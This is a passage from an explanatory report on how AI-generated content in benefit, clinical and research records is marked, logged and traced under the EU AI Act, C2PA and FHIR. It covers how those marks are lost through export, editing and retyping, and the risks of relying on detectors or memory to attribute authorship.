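Standard editing includes correcting spelling and grammar, and the Commission also exempts translation and the transcription of conversations. Summaries need a mark. It is less clear when rewriting does. The guidelines define editing as going beyond the exception if it materially affects the "meaning, style or intent" of a text, but their example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning". If a model puts a note into a more official tone without changing any facts, the provider apparently must mark it under the definition but not under the example. The definition is probably the safer guide, because an example can show a clear case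 without setting the minimum change that requires a mark.

### Layers of marking in the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify a marking method. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Providers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply.

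Signatories normally apply two layers of marking, signed and time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark. IPTC (2026) interprets the Code's references to relevant metadata standards as pointing to C2PA. The requirements for text depend on its format and length:

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file, 200 tokens or more | Yes | Yes |
| Text in such a file, under 200 tokens | Yes | No |
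| Free-form text, such as a chat reply, over 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Free-form text, under 200 tokens | No | No |

In English, the assessor's 120-word note would be roughly 160 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the AI system writes the note straight into a database field, the Code therefore probably requires no mark. The guidelines do not clearly exempt a text of that length, since their examples of short output are single words and captions. A provider could argue that no reliable method exists for marking so short a text. Bontcheva and colleagues support that argument by stating that free-form text cannot carry metadata, although C2PA embeds metadata in such text as invisible characters.

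The Code does not specify how to treat tables. A CSV file has rows and columns, so it is not quite free-form text, but it has no standard place for metadata. If a model generates 5,000 fictional patient records and exports them as CSV, each value is a short sequence, but the whole file is long. The stronger reading is that the file counts as long, so the provider has to mark it if possible. The table watermarks described earlier might be suitable, since the patients are not real.

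Even a compliant mark may contain little information. The metadata must state whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to add the system's name, the company and the time. They treat the model version as optional. A provider's detector may show which parts AI changed, but does not have to. An earlier draft asked deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content in their disclosures, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this classification.

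The Code lets a provider log its system's output so that people can check whether a text came from that system, but only as a supplement to other marks. An append-only log suits database records better than a watermark does, but it would not satisfy the Code by itself. Providers that log output must limit how long they keep it and delete it once it has served its purpose.

A more helpful rule for auditing old records is that a provider replacing its detector must ensure the new one can still recognise earlier marks. If the provider stops offering a detector, for example because it goes out of business, it must hand the detector to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The agency's auditor would then have to ask those authorities for help.

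### Logging duties for high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, as with some medical devices.

Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* reproduces the logging rule. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

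1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
2. helping the provider to monitor the system after its release;
3. helping the deployer to monitor how the system operates.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the times of use and the people who verified a match. For a benefits system, a narrow reading would require entries only for errors, warnings and updates. A broader reading would require an entry for every output, because a deployer can hardly monitor a system without knowing what it produced. The broader reading better fits the article's stated aim of traceability. But even that reading does not clearly require the log to include old and new values, as the EU's draft rules for drug companies would. Article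 12 also does not require an append-only log.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. If the AI system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the only copy. Both must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

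These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
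| Other older system | Only after a significant change to its design |

A system counts as older if the provider released it before the relevant date for new systems. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a vendor can keep selling identical copies after that date. A private insurer that buys a copy in 2029 might never have to keep logs under the Act.

### Three edits to a benefit claim

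Suppose the agency is in the EU and handles an identical claim in March 2028 with a newly released AI system. By then, both sets of rules apply to new systems.

| AI edit | Mark | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling in the case note | No, if the meaning stays the same | No for a separate spell-checker |
| Drafts the case note | Yes in principle, but the Code requires none in a database field under 200 tokens | Depends on whether the tool helps to evaluate eligibility |
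| Fills in the income from a payslip | Probably not | Possibly not for a separate payslip reader |

If one system makes all three edits and also recommends whether to grant the benefit, the recommendation makes the system high-risk, and the logging duty would apply to all of it. The last column therefore matters only when the agency uses separate tools.

The exception for standard editing depends on how an edit affects meaning, not on how many letters it changes. A spell-checker that turns "hypotension" into "hypertension" changes two letters and the diagnosis, from low to high blood pressure. That is a substantial alteration, but the provider would presumably have classified the tool as an assistive editor before anyone used it. Nobody would notice at the time that this correction needed a mark.

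A model that drafts the note generates new text, so neither editing exception applies. The assessor's approval doesn't remove the provider's duty to mark it either, since the exception for human review concerns deployers' disclosures about published text. It is harder to decide whether a separate drafting tool needs a log. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as preparing for a person's assessment. A tool that summarises an interview might qualify, but one that writes "the claimant meets the income condition" is already evaluating eligibility, not just preparing for the assessment.

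The guidelines offer two grounds for leaving the numeric income field unmarked, because the entry is short and the system extracted it from a document. The first ground is stronger, since the second depends on an "internal analytical process", and filling in a benefit claim is not obviously one. A system that reads payslips may also be exempt from the logging duty, because the Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task that is not high-risk. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which can include evaluating their finances. Copying a figure is probably not profiling, but estimating a missing income from someone's job and address probably is.

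The income edit could therefore go unmarked and unlogged, even though a misreading could decide the claim. The same may be true of the corrected disability code, because the output is only three characters long. An agency could avoid this gap if its contract required the vendor to provide field labels and logs.

### How long the evidence lasts

Marks show readers that AI produced a text, while logs serve auditors. The European Commission says that providers need not keep a full history of the content, and that they should not process information about its creator for marking purposes. An auditor needs both the history and the creator information, along with the name of whoever approved the result.

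Logs are meant to let the provider, the deployer and the authorities reconstruct what a system did. Authorities can request them from the provider. The 2026 amendments also let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. An equality body could use this route to investigate whether the software had wrongly reduced disabled people's benefits, if the logs still existed.

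The agency could delete the logs for the March 2028 claim in September 2028 if it considered six months appropriate. In that case, an auditor who opened the file three years after the decision would find no logs. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after its release, so the auditor could still read how the system was supposed to work, but not what it did to this claim. By comparison, drug companies in the US must keep the audit trail for as long as the record, and California police must keep an AI's first draft for as long as the report.

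Enforcement of the Act can also continue after the logs have been deleted. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems directly, has five years to impose a fine. It can order a company to preserve data, but that comes too late for logs the company has already deleted.

The agency has good reason to treat six months as a minimum. If claimants can appeal after a year, a shorter period is hard to defend as "appropriate". But the logs may contain health and income data, which the agency should not keep longer than necessary under data protection law. A practical compromise is to copy the few log entries that concern a claim into the claim file when the agency decides the claim. The agency can then delete the rest of the log on schedule and keep those entries for as long as the claim file.

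## Moving a marked record from one system to another

The AI Act does not require organisations to keep a vendor's marks when they copy data, so whether a mark survives depends mostly on the file formats and programs the data passes through.

### One potassium result in five steps

Suppose an outside laboratory measures a hospital patient's potassium at 3.1 mmol/L, which is low, and sends the hospital a PDF report signed with Content Credentials. The hospital stores the file in the patient's record. HL7's example of such a stored report holds the PDF as 65,080 characters of encoded text. Decoding the text returns the same bytes, so a manifest inside the PDF would still match the file.

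In the second step, an AI system reads the PDF and creates a FHIR Observation, but it misreads the value as 3.7, which is in the normal range. A nurse, Tom Hale, approves the entry without opening the PDF. The Observation gets the AIAST label, and a Provenance resource lists the AI system as author, Hale as verifier and the PDF as the source. The laboratory's signature does not cover the 3.7, but an auditor can follow the link to the PDF and find the 3.1.

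It is easy to link a Provenance to the wrong resource. In HL7's example of AI extraction from a PDF, the Provenance lists no human verifier, and its target is a transaction bundle, a package of resources that one system sends to another. The receiving server normally unpacks the bundle and stores the contents separately. An auditor who then searched for every Provenance that targets a potassium Observation from the bundle would find nothing, unless someone had also listed that Observation as a target.

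Third, the hospital exports 5,000 results to a CSV file for a research team:

```
patient,test,value,unit,date
P-1182,potassium,3.7,mmol/L,2026-03-09
```

The file has no column for the label or the verifier, so the export program drops both. The hospital could add a C2PA manifest as a sidecar file. It could also embed one in the text as invisible characters, but according to the documentation of the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the C2PA specification reserves this method for cases where no other embedding is feasible. Either manifest would be tied to the file, and the fourth step does not carry the file forward.

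In that step, the research team imports the rows into its own database and replaces each patient number with a study code to protect patients. If the export included the Observation's identifier, the team may well delete that too, because it leads back to a patient. Without the identifier, an auditor can't trace a row to its Provenance unless the hospital keeps a private table that matches study codes to Observations.

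Finally, a reporting program prints the 3.7 in a PDF summary of the study and signs the file. The signature is valid, and the manifest contains no mention of AI. C2PA lets a program declare that an ingredient came from AI even if the ingredient has no manifest of its own, so the summary could have disclosed the extraction, but by then the program has no information that it happened.

| Step | Marks present afterwards | Marks lost | Available only through a pointer |
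|---|---|---|---|
| PDF report | The laboratory's manifest | None | None |
| AI extraction into FHIR | AIAST label and Provenance | The manifest, as protection for the number | The signed PDF |
| CSV export | None, unless the hospital adds columns | Label and verifier | Provenance, if the file includes the Observation's identifier |
| Research database | Any added columns that the database accepts | Often the Observation's identifier | Provenance, through the hospital's private table |
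| PDF summary | A new manifest for the summary | Any AI column that the program does not read | Provenance, if the summary prints study codes |

A hospital could measure these losses by sending labelled test results along the whole route. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define a mark's durability as the chance that a checker can still recover it after the changes files undergo in circulation. They wrote about images and video, but the measure also suits records. If each of the four transfers preserved 90% of the labels, and the losses were independent, about 66% would reach the summary (0.9⁴).

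A mark that survives the move can also become wrong. If a researcher finds the PDF and corrects 3.7 to 3.1, an AI label in the next column may remain even though a person supplied the new number. Jia and colleagues therefore distinguish between recovering a mark and establishing that it still supports the same claim about the same content.

### The same facts in four formats

Marks can lose meaning even when both systems support them, because the formats divide up the facts differently.

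| Fact | W3C PROV | FHIR Provenance | C2PA | Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI involved | A software agent, with no special type for AI | Reason code AIAST | *digitalSourceType* | Contributor type "ai" or "mixed" |
| Part affected | A separate entity for each part | Target, which can be one field | Optional region | Range of lines |
| Model | Custom attributes of the agent | Device, with its version | Software agent and optional model name | Optional model identifier |
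| Input | *used* | Entity | *inputTo* ingredient | Link to the conversation |
| Human reviewer | A separate activity by a person | Agent with the type "verifier" | Level of oversight, without a name | No field |
| Time | Start and end of the activity | When it happened and when someone recorded it | Time of the action | When the tool recorded the trace |

The most harmful fact to lose in a transfer is probably which parts of the record AI affected. Suppose a hospital exports 5,000 results from FHIR to a CSV file, and the 200 that AI extracted are labeled in FHIR. If the export program signs the file with a single source type meaning "a mix that includes AI content", the statement is true, but a second hospital can't use it to restore the labels. If the second hospital labels every result as AI-extracted, 4,800 labels will be false, and if it labels none, 200 will be missing.

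Hale's approval has no full equivalent in C2PA. *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, a file on Google's code-hosting site, lists the specification's three levels of human oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. A converter could choose "human-validated", but an auditor would no longer know whom to ask about the check. Cursor's Agent Trace has no reviewer field, and the nearest value, "mixed", would be false because Hale edited nothing.

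Agent Trace's value "unknown" has no equivalent in FHIR, where the AI label is either present or absent. A converter that omits the label for "unknown" content makes that content look like human work.

Converting a record can also change the meaning of its inputs. A prompt that C2PA records only as context would get the role "derivation" in FHIR, so the result could appear to derive from the prompt.

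HL7's draft of FHIR Release 6 includes an official mapping from FHIR Provenance to PROV. HL7 describes every part as formally mapped, but the table has no PROV entry for the signature, the policy, the time of recording, or the fields that identify an agent and whoever it acted for. Some of these blanks look like unfinished work, since PROV has *actedOnBehalfOf* for delegation. The missing signature is more serious, because even if a converter copies the signature as data, it will not validate against the converted record.

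### Platforms that missed each other's labels

The clearest measurements of marks failing between systems come from tests on social media platforms. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest rate. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

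Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit, in October 2025, when Indicator found correct labels on only 169 of 516 posts.

IPTC's summary of the March study explains much of the pattern. Meta, Google and OpenAI all describe AI content with the same IPTC vocabulary, but Meta puts the value in a photo's ordinary metadata, while Google and OpenAI put it in a C2PA manifest. Instagram seems to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifest. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which fits its score of about two thirds. Pinterest checks both places but missed Google's marks, because Google and OpenAI use different versions of C2PA and Pinterest handles only OpenAI's simpler one.

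Indicator counted visible labels, so its results can't fully separate platforms that failed to read a mark from those that read it but displayed nothing. The results also varied with the device used for uploading. Still, the study is a warning to hospitals and agencies that agreeing on a code such as AIAST is not enough if the receiving system doesn't check the place where the sending system writes it. IPTC recommends that AI companies put the value in both places. That would help with platforms that read only one, but it creates a second copy that can later differ from the first.

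### A valid manifest and a contradictory watermark

Two marks can contradict each other even when both pass their checks. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and hid a 256-bit watermark in each. They signed two copies of every image, one with a manifest that disclosed the AI model and one with a manifest that listed only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor" and left out the source type. The team says C2PA permits this omission.

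Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The public Content Credentials checker labelled the first copy as AI-generated and the second as edited by a person. It displayed a warning about an unrecognised issuer, because the team had made its own certificate, but it did not check for the watermark.

The team proposed a joint check that reports a contradiction when an image has a valid manifest that does not disclose AI but also carries the watermark. The check counts the watermark as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits match, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a trillion images. The team also put marked images through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing them, and the worst-affected image still kept 90% of its watermark bits. The check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, 2,000 of which were contradictory.

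The perfect score is less impressive because the team chose a strong watermark and wrote both manifests. Once the software could read the two marks, it only had to look up the answer. The test included no camera photographs and only one watermarking method. The test does show that the contradiction is easy to produce and that an ordinary checker misses it.

A potassium value has no watermark to compare because a single number can't hold one. The equivalent contradiction would be an Observation with an AIAST label and an audit log that lists Hale as the author of the 3.7.

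### What an archive should do when marks disagree

When marks conflict over whether AI was used, Jia and colleagues recommend treating the conflict as a separate state and keeping it in the file, instead of using the stronger score to resolve it. There is some reason to believe whichever mark indicates AI, because a manifest that omits AI is weak evidence against a positive match. But marks can be forged or copied. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of watermarks for one class of image generator, in which a single marked image could be enough to imitate the mark.

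For an archive, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Keep the original file and both marks, and save each check's result with its date and the software version, since approved C2PA validators can disagree about the same file.
2. Establish which part and which version each mark covers. An image can come from AI and then receive a human edit, in which case both marks are true.
3. If the marks still disagree, enter the status "conflicting". Keep it separate from "never marked", "mark lost" and "mark no longer valid".
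4. Look for evidence from a different source. Two marks that depend on one vendor's account system may share the same error.
5. Until someone resolves the conflict, check the value against its source before relying on it, and do not accuse anyone on the strength of one mark.

The second step settles the apparent conflict between the study summary and the hospital's Observation, because the summary's manifest describes the program that made the PDF and the AIAST label describes how the hospital got the number. The conflict over Hale needs the fourth step. The laboratory's PDF would prove that 3.7 is wrong but not who entered it, so the archive would need the AI vendor's request log from that day.

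### Carrying the history or carrying an identifier

An organisation can try to prevent such losses by sending each record with its full history or with an identifier that leads to a log.

A full history lets the recipient investigate without asking anyone, but it also discloses everything it contains. If the potassium result were sent with its source PDF, the researchers would get the patient's name, which the study code was meant to hide. They would also get Hale's name. Microsoft has released a prototype for protecting the identity of people who sign C2PA manifests, but hiding the signer doesn't remove a name printed in the PDF.

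The size of the export depends on what the history includes. If each of the 5,000 results came from its own PDF of the size in HL7's example, the encoded PDFs would add about 325 megabytes. Identifiers of 36 characters would add 180 kilobytes. Storing either would be cheap, but many research databases would have nowhere to put the PDFs.

If the hospital sends an identifier instead of the full history, it can decide who sees the prompt, the PDF and the nurse's name. It can also update the log. If it later discovers that the model misreads potassium values, it can add a warning for anyone who looks up the result. Histories already sent out would not include the warning.

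An auditor who needs a log held elsewhere depends on whoever keeps it. An identifier that points to the log works only while someone maintains the service that turns it into a working address. In Cursor's example of Agent Trace, the link to the conversation leads to Cursor's own server, so the company controls whether an auditor can read it. A keeper can also close, delete old entries or refuse access. Each lookup may reveal which record an auditor is examining, which is awkward if the hospital is under investigation. A shared national registry would avoid dependence on each hospital, but Jia and colleagues warn that a widely used registry can become a common point of failure.

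The best arrangement for most records is probably to send the few facts that a reader needs at once, together with an identifier and a hash of the log entry:

```
study_id,test,value,unit,ai_fields,model,reviewed,log_id,log_hash
S-0731,potassium,3.7,mmol/L,value,LabReader 2.1,yes,e52c...,9b0f...
```

The researchers can see that AI supplied the value and can exclude it or ask for it to be checked. The log identifier should be random, so that only people with access to the hospital's log can use it to identify the patient. The research database still has to accept the extra columns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining C2PA with logs and contractual warranties. A data-sharing agreement could require the research team to keep these columns in every later export.

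The hash makes auditors less dependent on the hospital. If the hospital deposits an encrypted copy of the log entry with a second institution and arranges for authorised auditors to get the key, they can still read the entry after the hospital's server is gone. They can then use the hash in the row to check that the decrypted entry matches the original.

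## What stays traceable after a person edits or retypes AI output

Extra columns and log identifiers can carry a mark through an export as long as software does the copying. People also move AI text by hand, and they often reword it on the way. Suppose the language model at the invented benefits agency drafts a note containing the sentence "The claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes." The sentence can enter the file as the assessor's own in four ways:

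1. Light editing: she changes "cannot stand" to "says she cannot stand" and saves the note.
2. Paste: she copies the sentence into another system, which records her as its author.
3. Retyping: she reads the sentence on one screen and types it into another, either word for word or in her own words.
4. Approval without change: she clicks "accept", and the system files the note under her name.

| Route | Field label | Log | Signed manifest | Watermark in the wording |
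|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light editing | Survives if the software keeps it after a human edit | Shows both versions if the system logged the draft | No longer matches the text | Mostly survives in a long text |
| Paste | Usually lost | Stays in the first system; the second logs a human entry | Usually lost | Survives |
| Retyping | Lost | Stays in the first system; the second logs a human entry | Lost | Survives exact copying but not rewording |
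| Approval without change | Survives if the software keeps it after approval | May name only the approver | Survives if the file stays the same | Survives |

Labels and manifests depend on software to carry them along with the text. A manifest written in invisible characters can survive pasting but not retyping. A watermark in the wording remains even when someone retypes the passage, as long as they copy it exactly.

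Pasting may be part of the normal workflow. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, cites a comparison in which most of them required users to copy and paste notes into the health record. A saved first draft, like the one Draft One can keep for police, helps with all four routes, but the auditor has to know the draft exists and find the right one.

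### How much clinicians change before signing

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who tried an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of the 7,545 notes. The physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (15%) unedited. A label reading "drafted by AI, reviewed by a physician" could therefore describe an untouched draft or one with most of its words changed.

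The physicians also graded 356 drafts and found that 19 (5.3%) contained errors that could cause serious harm. At that rate, seven or eight of the 143 unedited notes would have entered the chart with such an error. The true number may be lower, because physicians had more reason to leave a good draft alone.

Knowtex, which sells another AI scribe, reports far less editing. *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026) found that clinicians kept 97.99% of the company's drafted text across more than a million signed encounters. This figure doesn't count text that clinicians added. Kang and Zhang acknowledge that it may also include templates that clinicians never meant to change and material carried forward from earlier visits. They suggest comparing the share of text kept with the time spent on review, since a high share with almost no review time could mean that clinicians were signing without reading.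 They do not report review times for the million encounters, so the 97.99% could reflect good drafts, careless approval or both.

Editing was heavier at the University of California, Irvine, where the record system's audit trail preserved the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted sections with their final versions. The final text contained 28% fewer everyday health expressions and 29% fewer clinical terms. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 28 made very large changes and four changed no terms. Those four may still have edited other words, because the study counted only terms in its dictionary.

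Small edits often change clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Clinicians changed details of tests or procedures in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, but language style in only 7%. In one example, a clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to", turning a stated cause into a probable one. Git AI's line ranges, which credit the last editor, would attribute the whole line to the clinician.

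Clinicians also add facts that the AI was never given. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 encounters in which clinicians used an AI scribe, focusing on the diagnosis and treatment plan in each note. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model's input did not support. Such information may be correct, for example if the clinician had seen a recent test result.

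*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most notes before signing and worked hardest on the assessment and plan. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that doctors added a median of 50 words per note across 248 notes and deleted a median of zero. The AI's wording would be largely intact in those notes, but mixed with the doctors' text. Because of such additions, separate labels for each section would be more accurate than one label for the whole note.

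### Replies to patients

Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the early research consisted largely of surveys, evaluations and quality-improvement projects, including a 2024 two-stage observational study by Chen and colleagues. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all of them needed editing.

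*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent in 2024. The clinicians saw the AI's draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%), but only 227 of those replies matched it by at least 10% on one measure of shared words. Among those 227, the median reply reused about 86% of the draft's words.

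The other 302 replies are harder to classify. They matched the draft by less than 10% on the first measure, but their median overlap on a second measure was 58%, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page. The 16% is presumably because any two answers to the same question share some words, so the 302 probably retained something from the drafts. An auditor who relied on one similarity score could easily misclassify them. Even the clinicians who started from a blank page had seen the draft, and it may have influenced what they wrote.

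Some doctors tell the AI what to change instead of typing the changes themselves. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing AI drafts directly or giving the AI instructions for editing them. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. When doctors give instructions, a record of typing alone would omit much of their contribution, because the AI writes the final words even if the doctor decides what they should say.

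A hospital can compare AI drafts with clinicians' replies only if it keeps the drafts. Stanford's health system had both the AI draft and the clinician's reply for 146,681 messages from about three months, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025). An auditor with those pairs can see exactly what changed without needing a watermark.

### Watermarks in edited prose

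Without a saved draft, an auditor might look for a watermark. One common design uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model favour green tokens. The detector counts the green tokens. In ordinary text, about half will be green by chance. If g of T tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2),

measured in standard deviations, like the scores for watermarked tables.

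Suppose 75% of the tokens in the assessor's 160-token note are green. The score is then about 6.3, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a billion times. If she replaces 9% of the tokens, scattered through the note, about 28 tokens lose the pattern, because each replacement also affects the next token, whose colour depended on the old one. The score falls to about 5.2, which is still strong evidence that the note was marked.

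If an editor replaces 69% of the AI text, roughly the average for the heaviest editor in the study by Taylor and colleagues, the detection score falls to about 0.6 when the changes are scattered, or 1.9 when the surviving AI text is in one block. Neither score is high enough to identify AI text with confidence.

Mixing AI text with human writing has a similar effect. If she pastes the unedited note into a report with 1,440 tokens of her own, the score for the whole report is only 2.0. A detector could still find the passage by checking each stretch of 160 tokens separately, since a score of 6.3 would stand out even after more than a thousand checks. This would not work for a single pasted sentence of 20 tokens, because even if 15 were green, about 2% of unmarked sentences of that length would have at least as many.

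These calculations assume that 75% of the tokens are green, but the share may be lower in a note full of diagnoses and set phrases, which would make the watermark harder to detect. The auditor also needs the vendor's key or detector. Like a saved police draft, a positive result shows who chose the words but not who supplied the facts.

### Detectors and the risk of false accusations

AI-text detectors look for typical features of AI writing and do not need a key. Light editing may leave those features in place, but heavy editing removes many of them. If a note mixes sentences by an AI and a clinician, a single verdict on the whole note will be wrong about some of them. People are not a reliable substitute for detectors. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people generally did little better than chance at recognising AI-generated text.

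Error rates measured on purely human and purely AI text are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on edited notes. A flag is also weaker evidence when AI wrote little of the material, as Horikawa and colleagues showed in tests of code detectors. A hospital that has kept its drafts could test a detector on its own signed notes and on notes the same clinicians wrote before they had AI. It should report the results separately for lightly edited, heavily edited and mixed notes.

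The tolerable error rate depends on what happens after a flag. A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to compare a note with its source, but it is far too high for accusing individuals. Suppose a hospital checks 300 notes from each of 200 clinicians, none of whom used AI. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 600 of the 60,000 notes, and each clinician would have a 95% chance of at least one false flag.

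To keep the chance of even one false flag across the whole audit at 1%, the hospital would need a false-positive rate of about one in 6 million notes. It could hardly verify that rate by testing. If a detector makes no errors on n human-written notes, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need to test around 18 million notes. A watermark's false-positive rate can be calculated from the random division of the vocabulary, without such a large test.

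Requiring several flags per clinician doesn't fully solve the problem. If false flags were independent, an innocent clinician would get 15 or more on 300 notes less than one time in a million. But a clinician whose normal style resembles the AI's might get false flags on 10% of notes, or 30 of the 300. An audit of individuals should therefore treat any number of flags only as a reason to look for other evidence.

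### What people remember

The auditor could instead ask the person who signed the record whether AI helped write it. Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember this. They asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each idea, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again and said whether the idea and the wording had each come from them alone or with AI support.

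| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These are estimates from a statistical model and cover only the items that participants remembered working on. The worst result, 37.7%, is worse than guessing. When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. The other marks are also weakest when people retype AI output this way.

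Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether they had identified the source correctly. For AI ideas written in the participants' own words, those who were right about the source were not statistically significantly more confident than those who were wrong. Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The test differs from clinical work because the participants had no professional stake in the answers. They also saw the finished sentence but not the original idea, and seeing their own wording may have led them to assume that the idea was theirs too. But an auditor who shows a clinician a signed note creates much the same situation, often after months instead of a week.

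A record of the work can correct people's memory of what they did without settling who deserves credit. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), Sahni, Dierk and colleagues had 20 people edit images with AI and mark which parts of the result came mainly from themselves, mainly from the AI or from both. They then reviewed a history of their requests and choices, summarised as a heat map showing how much they had interacted with the AI over each part of the image.

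Six participants reconsidered something after seeing the history. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, then remembered giving opinions about them and reclassified them as shared. Another remembered making a request about a road but still credited the AI, because they had given up on getting the road they wanted. Others agreed that the map showed where they had acted but objected to the credit it implied, because the AI had chosen the details.

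Some of these objections may have arisen because the researchers introduced the heat map as a display of human and AI creative effort. Even so, an organisation should store a person's account of their contribution separately from the log. If the assessor says the conclusion was her own idea, the log may show that the AI suggested it first, but not whether she had already thought of it.

### Recording the text as someone writes it

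Software can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording where text comes from as it enters a document. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, cites the memory study as one reason to do so and describes a tool called Reactant. A writer places an instruction, such as `<@edit: shorten>`, beside the text that an AI agent should change. Reactant then works roughly as follows:

1. It compares the document with the last version it saved. It labels any difference "unbound", meaning that the change happened outside the tool.
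2. It saves the instruction and the current text, along with details of the model if they are available.
3. The agent edits a copy and submits a list of the words it added, deleted or transformed.
4. Reactant checks that these changes turn the old version exactly into the new one, and saves both versions with the list.

The list can distinguish edits that look identical when two saved versions are compared. If "recieved" becomes "received", the agent may have corrected the word or deleted it and written a new one. But the list is the agent's own account, and Reactant can check only that it fits the text, not that it describes what the agent really did.

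For the assessor's note, a simplified history might look like this:

```
request:  "Draft a note from the interview"
before:   (empty)
after:    "The claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes."
agent:    Claims AI 2.1

request:  none (unbound)
before:   "The claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes."
after:    "The claimant says she cannot stand for more than ten minutes."
```

An auditor could see that the AI presented the limitation as a fact and that somebody later attributed it to the claimant. The second entry doesn't show that the assessor made the change, so the agency would have to combine the history with its login records to confirm who did.

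Xiao's colleagues found such histories useful. One of them traced a puzzling passage in a student's paper to a vague instruction that had also led the agent to change another file. But the account of everyday use covers only about four months and three experienced researchers, all of whom chose to use the tool. It doesn't show that hospital or agency staff would accept the tool.

Other tools record how text enters a document. According to Xiao, Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports, and Inputlog, a research tool, records keystrokes. A paste record would show that text was pasted even if its original label was lost. It might not identify the source, though, because text from a chatbot and text from a colleague's email can both be pasted.

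### What capture costs

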